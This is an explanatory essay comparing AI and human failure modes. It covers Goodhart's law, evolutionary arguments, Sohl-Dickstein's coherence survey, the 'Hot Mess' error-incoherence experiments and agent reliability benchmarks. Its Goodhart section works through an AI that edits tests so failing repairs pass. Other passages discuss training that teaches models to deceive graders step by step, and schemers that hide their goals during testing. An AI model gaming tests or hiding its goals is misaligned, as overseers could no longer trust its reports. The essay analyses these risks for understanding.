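Highly optimised tolerance applies to living things as well as AI, because evolution has tuned organisms in the same way. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of strength and fragility as unavoidable in both biology and engineering. According to Discover (2007), Doyle uses his own body as an example, because training for triathlons made it vulnerable to problems that other people rarely have. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for the pattern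 in three mathematical models of how cells grow and divide. The fragile mechanisms they identified are targets in clinical cancer trials.

*Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, explains how selection can favour a component that creates a new weakness, as long as the conditions it protects against are more frequent and damaging than the ones it makes dangerous. The balance organs in the human inner ear are an example. They work well on the ground, but a pilot in cloud who trusts them can feel level while the aircraft is in a steady turn, so pilots learn to trust the instruments instead.

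Highly optimised tolerance predicts that AI and people will fail in different ways, because training data and the ancestral environment presented different hazards. It does not predict that AI will fail more often overall. A well-tuned model should make fewer mistakes than a person on the cases its developers planned for, but may make more when conditions change.

### When a measure becomes a target

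Some AI safety researchers regard a neural network as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts respond to each other and to their surroundings, as in an ecosystem or a financial market. People who intervene in such systems often get results they did not intend. For instance, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but they attract so many drivers that traffic gets worse. Park managers bring in a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator eats native animals too.

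These researchers doubt that the usual engineering methods will work well on networks, which have no separate modules to check one by one. Backups, which engineers normally value, can also get in the way. A network often learns several copies of the same function, so disabling one copy to remove an unwanted behaviour may change nothing.

The way developers apply pressure may also matter. A low dose of antibiotic lets the hardiest bacteria survive and evolve resistance, whereas a high dose can kill them all. Similarly, if the people who score a model's answers are easy to fool at first and become stricter over time, the model can learn to deceive them in small steps, each of which raises its score. If the scoring is strict from the start, a small deception earns nothing, and training is less likely to produce a large one.

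Goodhart's law describes a common failure of optimisation, in which a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Suppose a company trains an AI to repair software and rewards it when the program passes a set of tests. At first the AI makes honest attempts 999 times in 1,000, and 30% of these pass. In the remaining attempt it edits the tests so that they always pass. Passing is an excellent measure at this stage, because more than 99% of the passes are genuine. But each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. Editing the tests passes 3.3 times as often as honest work, so the odds of editing rise by that factor in each round.

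After six rounds, the AI edits the tests in about 58% of attempts. The pass rate has risen from 30% to 70%, while the share of programs it actually repairs has fallen from 30% to 13%. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would think the training had gone well. The example assumes that the AI doesn't get better at repairing programs and that nobody notices the edited tests.

The LessWrong post *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the related prediction that a mind grown by training will care, in odd and specific ways, about things that merely correlated with the training signal. In the software example, the AI might end up pursuing passed tests for their own sake. Goodhart's law doesn't establish this forecast, because a model can exploit a bad measure without having any lasting goal.

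In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model that fails to do what training rewards and training that rewards the wrong thing. A more capable model should get closer to doing whatever training rewards, so they worry that badly chosen rewards will cause most of the remaining error in very capable models.

The evidence for the broader claim about complex systems is weaker. Critics point out that the claim is partly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand and control. Most of the examples also describe a single attempt, but a city that makes its traffic worse can learn from the result and try something else. Governments with separate branches still make mistakes, but this doesn't show they would do better without the separation.

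Engineers steer some complex systems very well. Carlson and Doyle mention highways, where lanes, ramps and alert drivers let far more cars through than random traffic would allow. They also mention pipes. In rough, twisting pipes, the flow of water becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number (which increases with the water's speed and the pipe's width) below 1,000. In straight, smooth pipes, the flow can stay orderly up to about 100,000, so much more water gets through at the same pressure, without anyone controlling the individual molecules. Such systems often look simple and predictable from outside, but a little roughness or vibration can still make the flow turbulent, and a bug in network software can do great damage to the internet.

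Pressure on a complex adaptive system is no reason to expect AI to fail more often than people do, or even in different ways. Goodhart was writing about people, and a clerk whose bonus depends on how many cases he closes may do the easy ones first and neglect the rest. His conscience and fear of losing his job may limit how far he goes. AI could be worse in practice if training applies more pressure to a single measure than an employer can, but this depends on how developers choose and check the rewards used in training.

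### What evolution has and has not tested

Animals with backbones have had eyes for roughly 500 million years. An animal that could not judge distances or recognise danger was less likely to leave offspring, so serious faults in these abilities tended to disappear. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Writing is about 5,000 years old. At 25 years per generation, humans have had at most 4,000 generations of abstract thought and about 200 of writing.

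Some writers conclude that developers have based AI on the part of the human mind that evolution has tested least. A language model learns mainly from text, which people produce with their newest abilities. It never has to catch a ball, avoid a predator or keep a body alive. Older abilities, such as sensing danger, may also support human reasoning in ways that nobody writes down. On this view, a model that reasons fluently could still lack some basic judgement that nearly every person has.

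Moravec noticed that skills people find effortless, like walking across a crowded room, are often the hardest to give to machines, while machines can do arithmetic easily. This became known as Moravec's paradox. One explanation is that old skills feel easy because evolution had so long to refine them, and engineers must reproduce that refinement. If so, older skills should generally be harder to build into machines.

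The training text may also be a poor sample of humanity, because people who write a lot online may be unusually opinionated or eager for attention. But a model does not have to resemble its average author. A network that learns to predict a chess champion's moves has to acquire some of the champion's knowledge, even if the data also includes many weaker players. Later training can draw on that knowledge.

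Evolution also favoured brains that led to more surviving offspring, even when this made them less reliable. For example, it favoured quick guesses that were wrong fairly often but took little energy. Selection acts only weakly on faults that appear after people have raised their children, which may be one reason why dementia is common in old age. Nor did evolution select people for their skill at modern tasks, such as classifying moles under a microscope.

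The essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that brains were never directly optimised for science and mathematics. At most, our ancestors' environment rewarded simple abilities such as telling four objects from five. People can barely multiply multi-digit numbers in their heads. Engineers can deliberately optimise AI for technical work. The essay treats this as a reason to expect dangerous machines, but it is also a reason to expect fewer mistakes in such work.

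Evolution left makeshift designs elsewhere in the body. In the human eye, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and exit through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. The brain fills in the gap so well that most people never notice it. A designer could start again with a better layout, but evolution can only modify what already exists, and the animal must still function after each change.

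Developers can also test an AI on a scale that is impossible with a person. A person would get tired and remember earlier questions, whereas developers can return a model to exactly the same state before each test. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* as about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After a million, the limit is about 3 in a million.

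Once developers find a fault, they can look for its cause inside the network and send one repair to every copy, whereas thousands of surgeons with the same bad habit would each have to unlearn it. The repair may cause new faults elsewhere, so developers need to repeat the tests.

Mass testing has the same limitation as tuning. The 3-in-a-million figure applies only if the test cases resemble those the system meets in use. If all million tests involve the common hazard from Manning and her colleagues' model, they give no information about the rare one. Brains evolved in real environments, where failures had real consequences, so they were exposed to hazards no one had thought to list. That may be the best remaining reason to trust a human brain in an unfamiliar emergency, but only if the emergency resembles something people's ancestors faced.

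The evolutionary argument predicts that AI will fail in different ways from people. AI should be weaker at skills that evolved long ago, such as perception, movement and judging other people's motives, and may be stronger at arithmetic or formal logic. A pocket calculator, for example, has no evolutionary history but multiplies far more reliably than people do. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect more failures only where AI takes over a task that relies on the older skills.

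### Aimless systems and accumulating errors

Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and their colleagues give a more mathematical reason to expect disorder in AI. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes step by step. The state includes the text so far, and each new word changes it. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps serve to improve some fixed measure, such as the distance still to travel. A language model is not automatically an optimiser, so developers have to train it to act as one.

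They argue that optimisers of a fixed measure are extremely rare, or "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". A set of measure zero can have infinitely many members, but a random choice almost never lands in it. The diagonal of a square, for example, contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart that lands at a random point in the square has zero probability of hitting the diagonal exactly.

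Hägele and colleagues add, in a summary of their work, that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the system's state. Dividing each dimension in half, for example, gives 1,024 regions for ten dimensions and about 10^30 for 100. A system that must head toward the goal from every region can go wrong in many ways. They conclude that nobody should expect an AI to act as an optimiser unless considerable effort goes into making it one.

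This is a claim about goal coherence, or how well a single stable set of goals explains an agent's behaviour. An agent with low goal coherence can still be powerful. A very capable person who wastes half his effort on conflicting projects may still achieve more than a less capable person who wastes none.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers the measure-zero argument with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude points out that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that language models cannot write coherent sentences. Developers run a directed search for useful behaviour rather than drawing a system at random from all possible ones, so what matters is how easily training finds a system that stays on task. In the comments, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed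 that some of their writing had overstated what the work implied for AI safety, especially for superintelligent systems.

The reply is a convincing argument against the idea that rarity alone makes optimisers unlikely. It is still unclear whether training finds them easily, and the answer probably depends on the length and difficulty of the task.

The researchers' other reason for expecting disorder is that random deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. A ship that drifts one kilometre to the left or right at random each hour will typically be about √100, or 10, kilometres off course after 100 hours. If a navigator removes half the deviation each hour, the ship will typically be only about 1.2 kilometres off course, however long the voyage lasts.

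The effect is just as large when a single uncorrected error ruins a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. People's errors accumulate the same way. The bottom row of the table uses HEART's starting figure of one error in 2,500 for a completely familiar task.

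| Uncorrected errors per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

Catching nine errors in ten lets the agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. But the problem returns on longer tasks, and at 1,000 steps the chance of success is again 37%.

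Both assumptions behind these figures can fail. Many errors are harmless, like a misspelt word in a note that only the agent reads. Errors may also cluster. If an agent gets every step wrong on one 100-step task in 100 and makes no errors on the rest, its error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of the tasks. The error rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict how often long tasks will fail.

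Correction is harder when actions are irreversible. A model answering a question can produce several answers and combine them, and Hägele and his colleagues expect this to reduce random variation in proportion to the number of answers. An agent can't do this with an email it has already sent, though it can check the draft or ask a person to approve it before sending.

Competition should encourage developers to build such checks. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the economic value of goal-directed behaviour among the reasons people expect advanced AI to have goals, as part of an argument she then criticises. A customer with a 100-step task will prefer an agent that completes it 90% of the time to one that completes it 37% of the time. Critics of Hägele and colleagues point out that AI companies are working hard to make agents stay on task for longer. But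 customers can reward reliability only if they can tell whether the agent has finished the job properly. Where they can't, companies may compete on speed or price and leave out the checks.

If the measure-zero argument were sound, it would predict that AI systems wander off their tasks, while many AI safety researchers fear that they will consistently pursue a wrong goal. It would not predict more disorder in AI systems than in people, who are also dynamical systems. The error-accumulation argument predicts that whoever makes more mistakes per step, or catches fewer of them, will fail more often. An agent that writes software may catch most of its mistakes by running the program. The same agent may have no comparable check when it negotiates a contract, whereas an experienced lawyer might notice from the other side's reaction that something has gone wrong.

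## How experts rank minds, machines and organisations for consistency

Theory alone does not settle whether AI systems pursue their goals less consistently than people do. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein asked fellow scientists about this. He suspected that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence rises, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. By contrast, many people who fear highly intelligent AI assume that it will pursue a single goal more consistently than any person or institution does, perhaps even taking over the world to achieve it.

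### How the survey worked

Fourteen people took part. All had a PhD or were studying for one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists: one of AI models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

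The people sorting by intelligence answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" A note told them that this was "about capability" and "explicitly not about competence", and that they should try to ignore "how effective the entity is at utilizing its intelligence". The people sorting by coherence received one question phrased in three ways, to reduce ambiguity:

- how well the entity's behavior can "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
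- how closely its behavior fits goals that hang together and do not conflict with each other
- "To what degree is the entity not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?"

A utility function scores every possible outcome, and an agent that optimises it always acts to get the highest expected score. For AI models, the raters were to consider behaviour in use, not during training.

Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entries separately for each rater. Nobody ranked both intelligence and coherence, so no rater had a reason to think about how the two were related. He then averaged each entry's ranks.

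### What the rankings showed

One set of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, AI models and organisations, and another set judged their coherence. Within each group, the entries judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. Raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein finds people "horribly incoherent", so he thinks a model that is about as incoherent and much less intelligent is doing badly.

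He suggests that evolution may explain the gap. Extra intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce, and neural networks face no comparable pressure. He admits in a footnote that evolution does not necessarily select for coherence. A peacock with a larger tail attracts more mates than its rivals, but large tails can leave the species worse off. He came up with the explanation after seeing the results, so the survey does not test it. One possible test would be to check whether longer-lived institutions are more coherent than others of similar intelligence.

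Comparisons between the groups are less reliable than comparisons within them. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual person for intelligence, because organisations consist of people and the rater saw no other way to compare them. A reader of the published data found that only two of the five raters had ranked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, above an oak tree. With rankings like these, comparing entities of equal intelligence matches AI models with very simple organisms, which gives little information about how the models compare with people.

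Ranks also show only the order of the entries. The average rank among 60 entries is always 30.5, so the results would look the same if every entry became twice as coherent. The ranks do not show how often any entry fails at a task, either.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across groups, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is still larger than the statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty covers only chance disagreement between raters. If six raters' positions for one AI model have a standard deviation of 15 places, for example, the standard error of their average is 15/√6, or about 6 places. If all six misread the question in the same way, their average will contain that shared error, and asking 600 similar people won't correct it.

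The way the lists were made may also have produced part of the trend. Suppose half of all organisations are clever and half are coherent, independently of each other, but those that are neither never become known. Among the known organisations, all of the ones that aren't clever are coherent, but only half of the clever ones are. Cleverness and coherence would therefore be negatively correlated in a list of known organisations, even though they are unrelated among organisations overall.

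Sohl-Dickstein calls his work a pilot experiment by a small group with similar backgrounds, and its results "suggestive rather than definitive". Hägele and colleagues took up his theory in 2026 and reported the same survey alongside their own experiments, so its second appearance adds no independent evidence.

### What the raters may have meant by coherence

The three phrasings of the coherence question can have different answers. A woman who efficiently pursues a dozen unrelated interests is hard to describe as optimising one fixed utility function, but she isn't undermining herself. A man who keeps starting and abandoning the same diet has one simple goal but undermines it. Raters who gave more weight to having a single goal would rank these two people in the opposite order from raters who gave more weight to self-undermining behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that such differences caused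 much of the disagreement, and he proposes varying the definition in future surveys to see how the results change.

The phrase about a single utility function also makes simple things rank as more coherent. A ball rolling downhill can be described perfectly as minimising potential energy, though nobody thinks the ball wants anything. An oak tree looks coherent because its behaviour is easy to summarise, but an oak short of water would not pull a lever to release some. Observers may also fail to understand the plans of more intelligent creatures. Sohl-Dickstein concedes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so for this reason.

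Capable agents also have more ways to be inconsistent. A person can leave a window open while the heating is on, but a thermostat cannot, because it controls only the heating. The person looks more disorganised but may still keep the house comfortable through a power cut, when the thermostat cannot control the heating.

Some of the AI models on the list have barely any behaviour to judge. Image classifiers, for example, only label pictures, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to pursue its goals inconsistently. The models are also old. In early 2023, the raters had no experience of the newer reasoning models that Hägele and his colleagues describe, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before answering. Their rankings are therefore poor evidence about current systems.

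Sohl-Dickstein warned that the trend might stop at some level of intelligence, if sufficiently intelligent agents examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. He would treat intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign.

### Incoherent but effective

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superintelligent AI consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Many AI safety researchers argued that this does not follow even if the survey's trend is real, because an agent can become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein had raised this possibility too. He described an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 9 for an agent with a capability of 10 that applies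 90%. Greater capability makes an agent less effective only if coherence falls faster than capability rises, and rankings cannot show whether it does.

The raters put the US Congress among the least coherent organisations. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub Kraus thinks that if Congress had the power to achieve almost anything, it would still take steps that serve many different goals, such as gathering resources. Another critic observed that people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, even though the amoebas may be far more consistent than the people. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* concludes that coherence, as the raters understood it, is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others.

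This is a good reply to anyone who finds the survey reassuring about powerful AI, but it matters less for ordinary reliability. If a company's agent abandons a third of its tasks halfway through, the company has a problem, however much the agent achieves on the rest.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that an AI's incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a consistent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with what people wanted. Kraus is sceptical, partly because a very clever and consistent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

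### Judging the same error by a person and a machine

The results of any such survey also depend on whether people hold machines to the same standard as each other, and often they do not. Buder, Becker and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Mere Algorithm Aversion* that several studies have found people judging a computer's errors more harshly than identical errors by a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

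One proposed cause is the perfection scheme, an expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly every time. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, tested it on two samples of American adults. In their first experiment, 541 people read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit they themselves had lost. Some read that a human surgeon or jury was responsible, and others that an "AI Robot" doctor or jury was. On a fairness scale from 1 to 5, the human versions averaged 2.72 and the AI versions 2.28.

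Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently, which lowered its fairness score by an estimated 0.10. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which raised the score by 0.03. Together these beliefs account for only 0.07 of the 0.44-point gap, so most of it has some other cause. One possible cause is that the surgical story described the human surgeon as a Harvard-trained veteran but gave no information about the AI's expertise.

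In the second experiment, Jones-Jang and Park tested expectations directly by asking 599 people to imagine losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job. Each participant read that experts had put their chance of success at either 97% or 50%. Participants judged AI and humans about equally when the chance was 50%, but judged the AI considerably more harshly when it was 97%. The expected chance made little difference to how they judged humans.

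The bad outcomes in the stories are not proven mistakes, and the participants rated fairness rather than accuracy. People do not always judge algorithms more harshly. Jones-Jang and Park cite earlier experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's on forecasts and music, where less was at stake.

People may also be more willing to excuse a person than a machine. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that people see a human wrongdoer either as fully responsible or as someone who made a mistake and is not to blame. The technology writer Om Malik argues that human failures are familiar, since everyone understands how a tired engineer could type the wrong command. But he also thinks there is good reason to worry more about AI, because a model that has learned something wrong can repeat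 the error everywhere it is used. If he is right, the harsher reaction to AI is partly a reasonable response to that risk.

### What a better survey would need

A double standard could explain some of Sohl-Dickstein's results. If raters marked down every machine by the same amount, AI models would rank below living creatures for coherence, as they did, but this would not make smarter models look less coherent than simpler ones. If people expect more of advanced models, as Jones-Jang and Park's second experiment suggests they might, raters would mark those models down more, which could also explain why coherence ratings fell as models got smarter. Nobody knows whether machine-learning researchers share the public's double standard.

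Researchers can measure how differently people judge humans and machines by attributing the same work to one or the other. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes dozens of these experiments, in which thousands of Americans reacted to scenarios such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, with either a person or a machine responsible. Its author thinks comparing machines with people gives a more realistic standard than the perfection people usually expect of AI.

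A hospital could do the same with biopsy reports. Suppose doctors rate a set of model-written reports 6 out of 10 on average when they know a model wrote them, and 7 when they believe a pathologist did. They rate real pathologists' reports 7.2. An ordinary survey would show a 1.2-point gap between pathologists and the model, but 1 point would come from the label.

A survey should also ask about a particular system doing a particular task. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) is subtitled "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One", and if people do this, one widely reported failure could lower their opinion of unrelated systems.

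Sohl-Dickstein suggests asking people to compare two entries at a time, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter, instead of ranking the long list. Researchers could turn the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means that about 64% of people would choose the higher-rated entry, so the scores would show the size of a difference as well as the order. More people could take part, since each could stick to comparing things they know about.

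He would prefer measurements to opinions. For an organisation, researchers could estimate the share of its money or staff time that goes on work unrelated to its mission. A charity that spent 30% of its staff hours on unrelated work would score 0.3 for incoherence, though someone would have to decide whether fundraising counts as part of the mission. For an AI model, researchers could measure how much its performance changes with small differences in the task's wording or in the random numbers used in training. The 2026 experiments partly follow this approach by giving a model the same task many times. One of the researchers has since said that calling the result "coherence" confused readers, because the experiments measure only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next.

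## How much models' results vary when a task is repeated or lengthened

Rerunning a model several times on a question it got wrong shows whether the mistake was an accident of one run. A retry or a vote may fix the problem if most of the other answers are right, but repeating the question is useless if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Sohl-Dickstein's survey could not show which case is more common, so he and several colleagues began to measure this in the summer of 2025.

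### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Statisticians split a predictor's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake on every run, to 1, when all the error comes from differences between runs.

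Multiple-choice answers can be averaged if each is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If A is the right answer to a four-option question, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model picks A on 60% of runs and B on the other 40%, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Each wrong answer lies at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from the right one, so the error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is the remaining 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60.

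| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| A 60%, the rest spread evenly over B, C and D | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, and the worst has the lowest. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it misses a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of runs it gets right, so a high score doesn't mean the model is bad.

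To calculate error-incoherence for a whole test, Hägele and his colleagues add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the summed error. The result depends on how a model's mistakes are spread over the questions. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies of a model judge cases with two possible verdicts. Their error-incoherence is 0 if they all get the same 5% of cases wrong, but 0.95 if every copy has a 5% chance of error on every case, although the error rate is the same.

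Hägele and his colleagues mostly used a version of the formula that replaces squared distance with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They report that squared distance and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also repaired software in SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the code, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

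Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also changed the worked examples that came before the question, so the variance there includes the effect of those examples as well as chance.

A model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer and on software repairs that took more actions. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every run. Such open-ended questions have no right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the responses differed in meaning.

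Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this pattern. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the result trivially obvious, since any mind makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. To control for difficulty, Hägele and his colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were substantially less consistent in the longer runs.

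This comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on runs that are already going wrong. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budget setting, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, a larger budget should have made the errors less consistent. The researchers think a larger budget lets models go back and correct themselves. A user may have reason to distrust an unusually long run, but these results don't support limiting how long a model can reason.

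*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a different kind of consistency: whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of having flu and a 30% chance of having pneumonia, with a 90% chance of recovery from flu and 60% from pneumonia. The overall chance of recovery must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%. If the model answers 60% when asked for the overall chance directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. The two models whose probabilities agreed best also reasoned the least, but a wording that drew out more reasoning did not change how coherent the answers were. The link between reasoning length and inconsistency in Hägele's experiments therefore does not extend to every meaning of "coherent".

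### Larger models

Making a model larger had mixed effects on the consistency of its mistakes. Hägele and his colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by difficulty. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. On easy questions, the remaining mistakes became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as consistent or became less so, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

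A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves a great deal. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 would have an error of 0.40, half of it from variance. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.07 would have an error of only 0.10, but 70% of it would come from variance.

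To study errors over many steps, the researchers trained small models on an artificial task, imitating a conventional program that starts somewhere on a bowl-shaped surface and moves downhill in fixed-length steps. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the steepest way down often doesn't point at the bottom. The models learned to predict each step from the current position, written out in digits. Each model then had to make the descent alone, starting each step from the position its last prediction had reached.

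Larger models ended up closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and his colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over a long sequence. Smaller models sometimes got stuck partway, which kept their variance down.

The researchers also expected combining several answers to reduce random variation, and tested this. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias did not change. For the model in the table that picks A on 60% of runs, averaging 32 answers would reduce the error from 0.80 to 0.32 + 0.48/32, or about 0.34.

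A company that needs a single answer could instead take a majority vote across repeated runs. With 101 runs of that model, A would win about 98% of the time. But if the model picked B, the wrong answer, on 60% of runs, adding more runs would make B more likely to win.

### Disputes over the "Hot Mess" results

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is a ratio and does not measure how much harm a model could do. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, yet it would rarely deviate from its target. If such a model were powerful and had a harmful target, it could be dangerous despite its high ratio.

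The critic also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis, because their abstract highlights "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent, although the results on size were mixed. In Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The critic thinks the increases in Qwen3 look like noise. In the artificial task, a small model that gets stuck on the slope has a large bias because it lacks ability, not because it pursues a wrong goal, so its bias reveals little about the consistent misbehaviour that AI safety researchers fear.

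Another complaint is that the researchers assume away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide their goals during testing. A schemer might make ordinary, inconsistent mistakes on a test and act very consistently later. Testing models on science questions and software repairs is unlikely to reveal this.

A commenter defended the research, arguing that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and would act the same way each time, so its failures should be consistent. Finding mostly inconsistent failures is then some evidence against such a goal. The commenter still thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. The commenter also pointed out that the critic had exaggerated in the other direction by claiming consistency rose with size in almost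 every experiment. The critic called that claim sloppy and changed it.

Another objection is that good players of many games deliberately vary their moves, so the measure could count a perfect player as incoherent. This would be a serious problem if people applied the measure to games or creative writing, but it matters less for Hägele's main experiments, where each task has a fixed target.

The researcher who conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other.

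Hägele and colleagues later revised both the paper and the blog post about it, replacing "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In the revised post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, where the original said "evidence". They also describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, add that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, and call the finding about longer tasks their most robust. The new wording addresses the complaint about the name, but only partly addresses the one about emphasis, because the paper's abstract still has the sentence about larger models that the critic had singled out.

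### Agents that attempt the same task five times

Hägele and his colleagues measured what share of a model's error comes from variation. A company that wants to deploy an agent also needs to know how much its results vary overall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers scored the agents on twelve metrics:

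- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs have the same outcome, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much the cost varies.
- Robustness (three): how far accuracy drops when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability (three): whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two.
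- Safety (two): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, for example by changing an airline booking or issuing a refund. Another team had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

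Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, but the runs still differed. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of other requests on the server.

If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average the score over all tasks. An early preprint misstated the calculation, and the published paper corrects it.

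Two agents can both have 80% accuracy and still differ greatly in consistency.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 80% | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance of success on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
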